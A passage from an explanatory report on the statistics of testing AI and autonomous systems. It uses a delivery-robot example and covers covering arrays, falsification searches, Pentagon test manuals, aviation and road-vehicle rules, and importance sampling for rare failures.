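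These records probably understate complicated failures, because a bug has to occur before anyone can report it. The 2010 guide suggests that as developers fix the easy bugs, the remaining ones may involve more factors. The records were also incomplete, and only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. However, failures in the medical devices, which were already in use, were easier to trigger than those in the software still under development. This is some evidence against the idea that only bugs that need unusual combinations remain once a product is in use.

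The finding is harder to apply to a robot. Kuhn and colleagues say that testing all combinations of a few factors is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if each factor has few distinct values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A road crossing meets neither condition, because traffic speed varies continuously and a collision may depend on a car braking, a pedestrian stepping back and the robot restarting, in that order.

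The 2004 paper also cites one early test of autonomous software. The software was the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of two classes of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

A covering array guarantees that the tester will try certain combinations of settings. The tester is sure to find the failures those combinations cause only if the failures occur every time. Conventional programs often fail this consistently, but a learned system on a real street may pass one test and fail another with the same settings because of differences nobody recorded.

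If the robot collides in 10% of crossings on wet nights, one run of the six-test array has a 19% chance of exposing the problem, because only two of the tests combine night and rain. Repeating the whole array 83 times would give 498 crossings, 166 of them on wet nights, and the team would almost certainly see a collision. If the robot collided in only 1% of wet-night crossings, the chance of seeing a collision would be 81%, and at 0.1% it would be 15%.

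Arrays of greater strength leave fewer repeats for each combination. Running the 24-test array 20 times would take 480 crossings. For any four factors, at least half of the 16 combinations of levels appear in only one of the 24 tests, so the robot would meet each of those combinations 20 times. If a failure occurs in 10% of crossings with one of these combinations, it has an 88% chance of appearing in those 20 crossings. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is 18%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% failure, the team would need to run every test 299 times, for a total of 7,176 crossings.

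More repeats don't help if the cause of a failure is missing from the list of factors. The vision system that mistook a shade of red for a stop sign would pass every test in an array whose factors were light, rain and distance, unless something of that colour happened to be nearby.

### Covering the operational design domain

Testers can also measure coverage for tests they have already run. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of all *t*-factor combinations that any set of tests includes. Ten two-level factors have 180 pairs of levels. A team that starts from the easiest conditions and changes one factor at a time runs 11 tests, which cover 135 of the pairs (75%) and half of the triples. The six tests in the array cover all 180 pairs.

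The same calculation works for a model's training images if someone has labelled the conditions in each. The robot's training set might include many scenes at night and many in rain, but none in rain at night. If the test set has the same gap, a high score on it doesn't measure performance on rainy nights. If the test set includes rainy nights, the team can compare performance on combinations that were in the training set with performance on those that were not. High coverage is still a weak guarantee, because a single blurred photograph is enough to count a combination as covered, and the calculation leaves out any object that nobody thought to label.

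A test set built for full coverage also includes conditions in the wrong proportions for estimating performance in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that test sets for AI must be both complete, covering all the important conditions, and representative, including them as often as they occur in use. In his example, a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained that figure by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs four to three.

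Wiesbrock starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of the things in the operational design domain, their properties and their relationships. Estimating the frequency of every combination of conditions would be impractical, so an expert specifies how often each condition occurs and describes the main dependencies, for example that summers tend to be warmer than winters. An algorithm computes a full probability distribution from these inputs, and testers draw their cases from it. Wiesbrock applies the method in detail to obstacle detection by driverless trains.

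Dependencies between conditions can matter as much as how often each condition occurs. If 40% of the robot's crossings are at night and 10% are in rain, wet nights could account for between 0% and 10% of crossings. They account for 4% if rain is equally likely by day and by night. A robot that fails only on wet nights could therefore have a failure rate 2.5 times the estimate that assumes independence.

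Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing ignores the statistical nature of AI, so its results are not valid without further information about the intended setting. He is right if a tester reports the pass rate of a covering array as the system's accuracy. But representative tests are poor at finding rare problems, because they seldom include unusual combinations. It seems better to cover such combinations deliberately and then weight the results, as the testers in the cats-and-dogs example should have done. Weighting corrects the proportions, but it doesn't add evidence about a condition that was tested only three times.

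### Letting each result choose the next test

*Falsification* is a search for a test in which the system breaks a stated requirement. A covering array is fixed in advance, but a falsification program uses the results so far to choose its next test, usually in simulation. It needs a measure of how close each test came to a failure, such as the robot's miss distance. Tests of driverless cars often use the *time to collision*, the time remaining before two vehicles would hit each other.

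A search that varies only a few settings may use a genetic algorithm. The algorithm combines settings from two simulated crossings that nearly ended in a collision, such as the van's speed from one and the pedestrian's timing from the other. It keeps the most dangerous results and repeats the process. When each test involves long sequences of movements by several road users, researchers more often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from repeated trials which movements bring the system closer to failure. Neither method is certain to find the worst case.

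*Bayesian optimisation* tries to make every test count, which is useful if each simulation takes an hour. It fits a model to the results so far, often a Gaussian process, and then balances two aims: exploring where the model is uncertain and returning to settings that already look dangerous. One simple rule is to choose the setting with the lowest value of

predicted miss distance − 2 × standard deviation

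If the model predicts 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 near a known problem, the value is 0.6. An untested setting with a prediction of 1.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a lower value, 0.3, so the program tests it first. If the robot does well there, the uncertainty shrinks and the search returns to the known problem. Lanus and colleagues, who call this kind of approach optimal learning, warn that claims about the untested conditions depend on other knowledge, such as physical laws.

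These searches work best when danger increases gradually. A robot that judges gaps badly will miss other vehicles by less and less as traffic speeds up, and the program can follow that trend to a collision. If glare blinds the camera only at certain sun heights, tests at other heights may show no trend that would lead the search to the failure.

A search for the smallest miss distance can also return an absurd accident in which every driver and pedestrian does something extraordinary. *Adaptive stress testing* looks instead for the most likely path to a failure. The tester describes the random events that can occur at each moment of a simulation, such as sensor errors or a driver's acceleration, and gives each a probability. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the events in one simulated crossing, the program looks for the sequence that ends in a collision and has the highest value of

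log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ)

where each probability may depend on what has already happened. A reinforcement learning program can pursue this by receiving a larger reward for likelier events and a heavy penalty for a crossing that ends safely.

In one path to a collision, a driver might accelerate violently (a one in 1,000 event) just as a pedestrian blocks the robot's way (one in 10,000). If the events are independent, the path has a probability of one in ten million. In another path, the robot's software misses a van in three consecutive images, with a 2% chance each time. Its probability is one in 125,000, so it is 80 times more likely and the engineers should examine it first.

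The result depends on accurate probabilities. Whatever hid the van in the first image will probably hide it in the next one too. If each miss after the first has a 50% chance, the second path has a probability of one in 200. Even with correct probabilities, the most likely path may account for only a small part of the failure rate, because thousands of less likely paths can add up to more.

Searches like these can help a team plan tests on a physical range. The robot's engineers could run 20,000 simulated crossings, group the collisions by cause, and find the point where each group begins. If there were five groups, they could then use 200 of their 500 real crossings to test the robot with a foam car, running 20 on each side of each point. If the robot crosses safely where the simulation predicted a collision, the engineers have a reason to check the simulator. They would need the other 300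 crossings for a wider range of conditions, because a search can't find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### Accidents that the system could not avoid

A program rewarded for causing accidents may do so by making everyone else drive badly. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected results from earlier studies in which researchers had checked who was responsible for simulated accidents:

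| Test method | Accidents | Not the fault of the car under test |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |
| Carla Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 |
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |

The totals can also mislead because tests may find the same problem repeatedly. DoppelTest, which reduces reckless driving by giving every car in the simulation the same autopilot, generated 330 scenarios, and 52 ended in accidents. Li and colleagues report that only four of those accidents were distinct, and that the other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

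Li and colleagues want critical tests to assume that other drivers obey the rules and to leave the car under test at least one safe course of action. Otherwise, good autopilots will fail the tests. These conditions make sense for deciding whether an autopilot has a fault. They would be too lenient for licensing the delivery robot, because the town's limit counts every collision and some drivers run red lights. The team should include accidents that other road users cause, but record them separately.

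### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Engineers often save effort by testing only the worst case. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry doesn't need testing with a 20-tonne one. Li and colleagues checked whether the same reasoning works for driving autopilots.

In each test, the autopilot's car approaches a junction where it has to give way. Another car is coming along the priority road at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane beyond the junction. The autopilot can wait, or it can go if it has enough time to get through and enough room to stop afterwards. The test is harder when either vehicle is closer to the junction. Any manoeuvre that is safe with the vehicles close is also safe with them farther away.

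The hardest test that a car can pass by going first follows from simple physics. A car 20 metres from the junction, moving at 5 m/s and accelerating at its maximum of 2 m/s², gets there in 2.6 seconds at a speed of 10.2 m/s. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs another 10.5 metres to stop. The other car, driving at the 50 km/h limit, covers 36 metres in those 2.6 seconds. The first car can therefore go safely if the other car is at least 36 metres away and the stationary vehicle is at least 10.5 metres beyond the junction. If the other car is more than 56 metres away, the first car can reach the junction ahead of it without changing speed, so a pass does not show that the autopilot detected the other car.

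In simulation, the researchers varied the two gaps around these limits for eight openly available autopilots. Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators are modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning and control. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems, which learn to drive directly from sensor data. The researchers tested each autopilot on merging, changing lanes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights, using a small number of starting positions and speeds.

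Every autopilot sometimes went when it should have waited, mostly near the limit where going becomes safe. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight made this mistake in 47.5% to 71.5% of the tests. These percentages depend heavily on how many tests the researchers placed near the limit, so they do not estimate how often the autopilots would crash in traffic.

Five of the eight also failed a test after passing a harder one:

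| Autopilot | Type | Situation | Share of tests with this failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Changing lanes | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Changing lanes | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merging | 4.9% |

Even an irrelevant change could affect an autopilot's decision. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited for both cars to pass when the researchers added a second one ten metres behind the first. Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merging tests.

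These autopilots can pass the hardest test and still fail easier ones, so a tester has to sample the easier tests too, without knowing where the failures are. If 4% of the easier tests end in failure, a random sample needs 74 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The tester would have to repeat that sampling for every combination of starting speed, distance and type of junction. An autopilot that varies from run to run could also, in a few cases, pass a harder test and fail an easier one by chance, so it is worth repeating both tests before looking for a cause.

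Li and colleagues found a similar problem within a single manoeuvre. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it started at 30, and Autoware needed 22 metres more. One might expect a car that brakes safely from 30 to brake at least as well from 27.5, because it passes through that speed on the way. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in braking, and all eight were inconsistent in accelerating. In one test, Carla's autopilot accelerated safely through a junction, but when the researchers restarted it partway through the same manoeuvre, it accelerated less and hit another car.

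Part of this inconsistency may come from the restart itself. A car on the road that has already begun to accelerate has a plan and a record of recent movements, which a newly started simulation may lack. Even so, testers cannot count one successful run as a test of every state the car passed through.

The researchers conclude that developers should design autopilots to behave consistently enough for worst-case tests to be valid, and they doubt that anyone could guarantee this for end-to-end systems. The study tested eight open autopilots in simulators, so its percentages may not apply to commercial fleets. Even so, a company that wants to be judged only on the hardest tests should first show that its system does not fail easier ones.

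### Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

Suppose a search runs 1,000 simulated crossings and 270 end in collisions. It ran 900 of the crossings with a low sun behind a pedestrian, because the robot collides 30% of the time in these conditions and never in any others. The 27% collision rate across all the crossings mostly reflects how quickly the search found these conditions and how long it kept testing them.

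In a town where one crossing in 100,000 has a low sun behind a pedestrian, the robot would average three collisions per million crossings, well within the limit of one in 10,000. In a town where one crossing in 1,000 is like this, it would average three per 10,000, three times the limit. The search would give the same results for both towns. Testers can get a collision rate from simulation if they know how much more often each condition occurred in the tests than in service and weight the results accordingly. The search programs that focus most on finding failures often don't provide these weights.

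A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. If 3,000 random simulated crossings include no collisions, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of one in 1,000 on the collision probability under the simulated conditions. An adaptive search of 3,000 crossings gives no comparable bound, because it may have used nearly all of them to follow a misleading trend.

How strongly a search that finds nothing counts as evidence against a fault depends on the chance that it would have found one if it existed. Suppose an engineer thinks the robot is equally likely to have or not have a certain kind of fault. If the search finds such faults 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 5%. If it finds them only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 49%.

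The team can estimate that chance by planting known faults in copies of the software and running the search on each copy with the same number of tests. If the search finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its success rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If it then finds nothing in the real software, the engineer would put the probability of a fault at about 29%, or between 16% and 39% given the uncertainty in the success rate. These figures assume that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. A team that plants only missed detections will learn little about whether its search can find timing errors.

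## What defence testers and regulators require

Real authorities are often less definite than the town in the robot example, which sets a limit of one collision per 10,000 crossings. The US military requires its testers to use statistical methods, but its manual on operational tests of AI sets no limit on failures. Aviation and road-vehicle regulators sometimes do set a limit, and they then accept many kinds of evidence besides failure counts to show that a machine meets it.

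### How the Pentagon adopted designed experiments

In 1998 the National Research Council concluded that military testers were not making full use of modern statistics. It wanted every performance estimate from an operational test to come with a confidence interval, and it urged the services' test agencies to use experimental design more. Warner (2013), in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap*, dates the next major step to 2009, when those agencies signed an agreement endorsing designed experiments. Michael Gilmore, who had just become Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wanted testers to state the confidence and power of each test and how well it covered the conditions of use. The agencies still disagreed about how to apply the methods, so he issued guidance in 2010 on what their test plans should contain, and a guidebook followed in 2011.

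Agencies needed staff with the right training to follow this guidance. Warner, Gilmore's science adviser, recommended that every agency have access to at least one specialist with an advanced degree in statistics, operations research or systems engineering. This was a modest recommendation, since the Army's agency alone had 934 staff. In 2012 the officials responsible for developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being designed, began their own seven-year plan. It included a centre of excellence to give programme managers statistical advice, at first on 20 selected programmes. Warner's report comes from the office that led the campaign, and it is stronger evidence of new guidance, courses and case studies than of better decisions about weapons.

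This advice has since become mandatory. Departmental regulations now require "scientific test and analysis techniques", the Pentagon's name for these methods, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), which covers test strategies and master plans, absorbed and cancelled the last edition of the DOT&E guidebook. The change matters because manuals state what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

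### The manual on AI and autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational tests, which assess a system under realistic conditions of use, and live-fire tests, which assess how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As issued, it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, even though it tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which are mostly associated with generative models.

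Many of the requirements concern data. Testers have to keep an independent test set that the developers never see, with some examples that resemble the training data and some that don't. To judge whether a test set is adequate, they can measure how much it differs from the training data and whether it includes the combinations of features that occur in service, which is close to NIST's combinatorial coverage. Testers must also allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces different models. Test strategies have to include simulation of conditions too rare or dangerous to test live, and a plan for validating the simulation.

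The manual sets no sample size, confidence level or permitted failure rate. It asks for an independent test set that grows to reflect the operational space "with statistical significance", but that phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies the difference the test should detect. The manual could have required every plan to state its own permitted failure rate and the chance that an unsafe system would pass, even though no single number could suit both a mine-hunting submarine and a system that sorts photographs. Other Pentagon rules also apply to these tests, and a good plan will include those figures anyway. But the robot's makers could follow every instruction in this manual with a test of 500 crossings, and an official reading their plan might not learn that 500 crossings without a collision would still leave collision rates of up to 0.6% possible.

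Much therefore depends on who reviews the plans. DOT&E decides whether to allow exceptions to the manual for programmes under its oversight. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The order did not change the manual, but losing reviewers probably weakens a rule that relies on their judgement more than it would weaken a rule with a fixed limit. Four months after the order, the separate office that oversees developmental testing published the guidebook on autonomous systems.

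### Average performance and rare failures

In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense asks developmental testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be enough to measure the average. But to predict performance between the tested conditions, analysts must assume that performance changes smoothly and that the scatter at the tested points indicates how large the errors could be. A learned model may satisfy neither assumption, so these experiments tend to make it look more predictable than it is.

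Physical systems can change abruptly too, but engineers usually know where. Aircraft behave differently near the speed of sound, and conversation over a voice link gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A tester can put extra trials at those points. For most learned models, no theory predicts where the equivalent points are. The department therefore recommends adversarial searches, mathematical proofs where possible, and test points that are closer together and cover a wider range than in an ordinary designed experiment. Denser testing may still miss rare failures. If the robot fails in one of every 10,000 situations, going from 500 random test situations to 1,000 raises the chance of including a failure only from about 5% to about 10%.

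The department also doubts that ordinary reliability statistics suit software, because software does not wear out and the discovery of its defects does not follow the usual failure-rate models. Software can have a meaningful failure rate without wearing out, because even a program that never changes will fail at some average rate if it meets difficult conditions at random. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office keeps the traditional definition of reliability in its test frameworks.

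According to the department's summary, those frameworks also criticise current test methods for assuming that a few test points can predict how an AI system will perform. They still call for designed experiments, but with more attention to extreme cases and to conditions that are rare in the training data. This seems sensible, as long as nobody treats the pass rate from such a test as an estimate of performance in service.

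A poorly chosen measure can undermine even a large test. The department gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose maker is rewarded only for catching attacks. The maker will accept many false alarms, perhaps so many that troops cannot use the detector. A detector that samples the air once a minute and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time would produce about ten false alarms a week. If troops will tolerate only one a year, a zero-failure test at 95% confidence needs about 1.6 million clean samples. One detector would take three years to collect them, but 36 detectors in different places could do it in a month.

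Testers and developers may also disagree about when to fix the pass mark. The department warns that setting evaluation criteria too early in a contract can obstruct the repeated redesign that machine learning needs. But the pass mark for a zero-failure test must be fixed before the test. A contract could therefore leave the criteria open during development and require the parties to agree on them before the final trials.

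### Using cheap tests to choose expensive ones

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises testers to combine several kinds of evidence because none is sufficient alone. They start with one component, such as a camera and its detection software, and run it through huge numbers of simulated scenarios. They then set aside conditions where the component is known to fail or to succeed easily, and save the costly live tests for the rest. If the live and simulated results disagree, they correct the simulation and run it again. Once the results agree, they add more components or conditions and repeat the cycle.

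This process should find the limits of a system's performance cheaply, but it risks skipping the easy conditions. Li and colleagues found autopilots that passed a hard test and then failed an easier one, so testers would be wise to run some live tests where success looks certain. They also need to record how they selected the conditions, or they can't weight the results to reflect real use.

The department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if the machine carries a validated *runtime assurance* system, a monitor like the robot's watchdog. Suppose the robot would collide in one crossing in 100 without its monitor, and the monitor prevents 99% of those collisions. The robot would then just meet the town's limit. If the team staged 299 dangerous crossings with a foam car and the monitor prevented a collision in every one, they could say with 95% confidence that the monitor fails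 no more than 1% of the time. The staged dangers would have to resemble the robot's real mistakes, which is difficult to arrange for mistakes nobody has seen yet.

The Department of Defense is more cautious about such monitors in its guidebook on AI. In the usual arrangement, the monitor switches control from the learned model to a simpler backup. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches in time, and that the backup can do the job. They also have to look for harmful interactions between the parts, so a monitor can reduce the testing of one component but add a good deal elsewhere.

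### After an update or a change of use

The Department of Defense's manual on AI requires the programme manager to decide which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. This is looser than the National Academies committee's rule, which calls for an operational test after every substantive update to a critical system. Under the manual, a monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or the environment. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly and support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

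Continued testing costs money that programmes have not traditionally set aside. The Department of Defense notes that test teams and facilities that might once have shrunk or closed after fielding will have to stay. A separate Pentagon directive requires developers of autonomous weapons to demonstrate, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. The Chief Digital and AI Office also suggests releasing a system in stages and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

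Thresholds work much better for frequent problems than for rare ones. If an update raised the robot's collision rate to one in 10,000 crossings, a single robot making 500 crossings a week would take 20 weeks on average to have a collision. If the same problem also made drivers brake hard more often, that increase might show up within days.

A system can also become less reliable when people use it differently. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon has no operator in continuous control who can adapt it like this, so testers would probably have to show whether it can handle the new task.

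Systems that keep learning in service are also harder to test, because a result applies only to the system as it was when tested. The department gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, including brown ground it could cross safely. Such a system can also lose what it learned in training about situations it seldom encounters. Rare but important situations are therefore among those where its performance is most likely to decline, and ordinary service would provide few chances to notice.

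### Agents for command and control

In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence existing methods could justify in such systems. It reviews 240 documented practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them.

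Testers assume they can bound the system's behaviour, specify its inputs and know in advance what it will connect to. They also assume that repeated runs behave alike, old evidence stays current and the system's objectives do not shift. Finally, they assume that results for the parts carry over to the whole and that a person can supervise the system in use. Agents weaken all eight assumptions because they choose their own sources and tools, pass work to other agents and keep memories from one session to the next.

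Memory alone can invalidate a zero-failure test. If an agent remembers its earlier runs, the system in run 299 differs from the one in run 1, so 299 runs without a failure do not establish a limit on any single failure rate. Testers could erase the memory before each run, but the limit would then apply only to an agent without the memories it will build up in service.

Richard and colleagues recommend an *assurance case*, a structured document with claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. They consider the argument the weak part for agents, because even sound tests may provide little evidence about the system in service. They found no support for broad claims about a whole system. As methods mature, testers might support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a limited mission or obeys constraints enforced while it runs. Each piece of evidence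 would expire under specified conditions, and a named person or body would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The review covers documented practices, so it could miss methods that armed forces keep secret. It does not test any particular agent or examine whether people can supervise these systems effectively, although military promises about agents rely heavily on human oversight. The 2024 manual, as issued, does not cover agents built on generative models.

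### Aviation: a number for hardware, a process for software

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than one in a billion flight hours. The number comes from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours.

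For hardware, a manufacturer supports this claim with failure statistics for the parts. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. Engineers can measure each unit's failure rate, but the result holds only if the units fail independently. European rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

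Regulators do not assign software a failure probability. Manufacturers usually follow an industry standard, DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. For example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Regulators thus accept a statistical claim about the hardware and an argument that the software was well engineered, which avoids requiring a test that Butler and Finelli showed to be infeasible. The objectives suit a neural network much less well than a program whose requirements engineers can trace to lines of code, because the network's behaviour comes from training data and millions of parameters.

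### Rules for automated driving

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard behind the false-braking calculation, leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptance criterion. One option is to require that a new function be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The manufacturer then works out how much testing is needed to show that the function meets the criterion. Under the standard, this statistical claim can form part of a wider argument, which must also cover the conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour.

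The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, judges some situations one at a time. The system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation defined what was preventable when a slower car cuts in ahead. Let *T* be the time to collision in seconds as the car enters the lane, and *v* the difference in speed in metres per second. The automated car has to avoid a collision if

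*T* > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before braking. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, *T* must be more than 1.18 seconds, a gap of about 12 metres. The rule spares a system from blame for accidents it could not have avoided. A car that passes at 12 metres may still fail at 20, so approval also depends on an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis. The UN has since drafted wider rules for automated driving, centred on a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety.

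The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the indicative figure equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Approval is instead based on audits, validated simulations, and track and road tests, and manufacturers must report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

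## Estimating small failure probabilities in simulation

European approval of fully automated vehicles already relies partly on validated simulations. For the delivery robot's team, simulation looks like a way around the budget of 500 crossings, because a simulated crossing needs only computing time. Very rare failures can require too much computing time even in simulation, so engineers use methods that estimate a small probability from far fewer runs. These methods save an enormous amount of computation when the tester knows roughly what causes the failures, but otherwise they can produce a failure rate that looks precise and is much too low.

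### The cost of plain simulation

In plain *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws conditions at random from the operational profile, simulates a crossing under them, and counts the collisions over many runs. If *p* is the true probability of a collision and *n* the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate, divided by *p*, is

relative error = √((1 − *p*) / *np*) ≈ 1 / √(*np*)

As with road deaths, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures counted. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 collisions, which means about 100 million runs if the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁶ per run. To be within 10% of the true probability with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 384 million runs.

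Suppose each simulated crossing takes ten seconds on one processor. With 1,000 processors, the team could estimate a rate near the town's limit of one in 10,000 to within 10% in under three hours. Estimating a rate of one in a million as precisely would take nearly 12 days, and the team would have to start again after each weekly update.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weights the results back to their true frequency. As before, let π(*x*) be the share of real crossings that take place under conditions *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability of a collision under them. Suppose the tester draws conditions from some other distribution, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

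*r* = Σ π(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [π(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The ratio *w*(*x*) = π(*x*) / *q*(*x*) is the *weight* of a run. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when run *i* ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the tester can estimate the failure rate by

*r̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ

This estimate is right on average as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a collision can happen. Its variance is

(1/*n*) × [Σ π(*x*)² *f*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) − *r*²]

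so the tester wants *q* to be large where collisions are likely.

The robot in the earlier example collides only when a low sun is behind a pedestrian, which happens at one crossing in 100,000 in that town. If the team gives each of 1,000 simulated crossings a 90% chance of these conditions, each collision has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.9, or about 0.000011. The 270 or so collisions then estimate the true rate of three per million with a relative error of about 5%. Plain simulation would need about 123 million crossings for the same precision. For a town where these conditions are more common, the team can reuse the same runs with larger weights.

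The variance formula also gives the ideal *q*. If *x* records every random event in a run, and so determines the outcome, the ideal *q* is the ordinary profile restricted to the runs that fail. Every run would then end in a collision and have a weight of exactly *r*, so a single run would reveal *r*. Building this distribution requires already knowing *r*, but a tester can try to approximate it.

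### Tuning the sampling distribution

The usual way to get close is the *cross-entropy method*. The tester chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and improves the choice over several rounds. In each round, the computer selects the most dangerous runs, perhaps the worst tenth, and fits the next distribution to them. If *I*ᵢ is 1 for a selected run and 0 for the rest, the next distribution is the member *q*_θ of the family with the highest value of

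Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*ᵢ log *q*_θ(*x*ᵢ)

For a bell curve with a fixed spread, this just moves the centre to the weighted average of the selected runs.

Suppose the speeds of approaching vans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h, and the robot collides with any van faster than 90 km/h, which happens in 3.2 of every 100,000 crossings. In the first round, the fastest tenth of the vans average about 67.5 km/h, so the second round uses a bell curve centred there. After weighting, the fastest tenth in the second round average about 83 km/h. With the third round centred at 83 km/h, about a quarter of the runs end in collisions, and fitting the curve to those runs moves the centre to 92 km/h. A final 10,000 runs with that distribution estimate the collision rate with a relative error of about 2%, whereas plain simulation would need about 70 million runs for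 the same accuracy.

### A small reported error and a missed failure

Now suppose the robot also mistakes very slow vans for parked ones and collides with any van travelling below 15 km/h. This happens in 2.3 crossings per 10,000, seven times as often as collisions with fast vans, and puts the robot well over the town's limit.

The tuning could easily miss this. If the first round has 1,000 runs, there is a 79% chance that none includes such a slow van, and each later round shifts the sampling further from low speeds. In the final distribution, a van has less than a one in 100 trillion chance of travelling below 15 km/h. The team would report 3.2 collisions per 100,000 crossings, give or take 2%, although the true rate is eight times higher.

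In theory the estimate is still unbiased. If a van at 15 km/h ever appeared in the final runs, its weight would be about 20 billion. With enough runs, such cases would restore the correct average, but no campaign is that long. The team also can't detect the problem from its own data, because it calculates the relative error from the weights it observed, which are all small and similar.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that when a bell-curve sampler misses one of two failure regions, its true relative error can grow exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the sample most likely stays moderate. They also tested this on an artificial problem with two failure regions and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. A simple cross-entropy search that used one bell curve found only one region and gave about half the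 true probability, but its calculated relative error was below 5% over most of the range. A search with two bell curves did well, but in practice a tester doesn't know how many to use.

An obvious precaution is to keep some runs in ordinary conditions. If a share *a* of the runs comes from the true profile, no weight can exceed 1/*a*. Let *W* be the largest possible weight. Then

*r* = Σ *q*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *W* × Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

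and the last sum is the failure rate among the simulated runs. By the rule of three, if *n* runs produce no failures of an unknown kind, such failures occur in service at a rate of at most about 3*W*/*n*, with 95% confidence. With half of the runs in ordinary conditions, *W* is 2, and the team needs about 60,000 runs to show that unknown failures are no more frequent than the town's limit.

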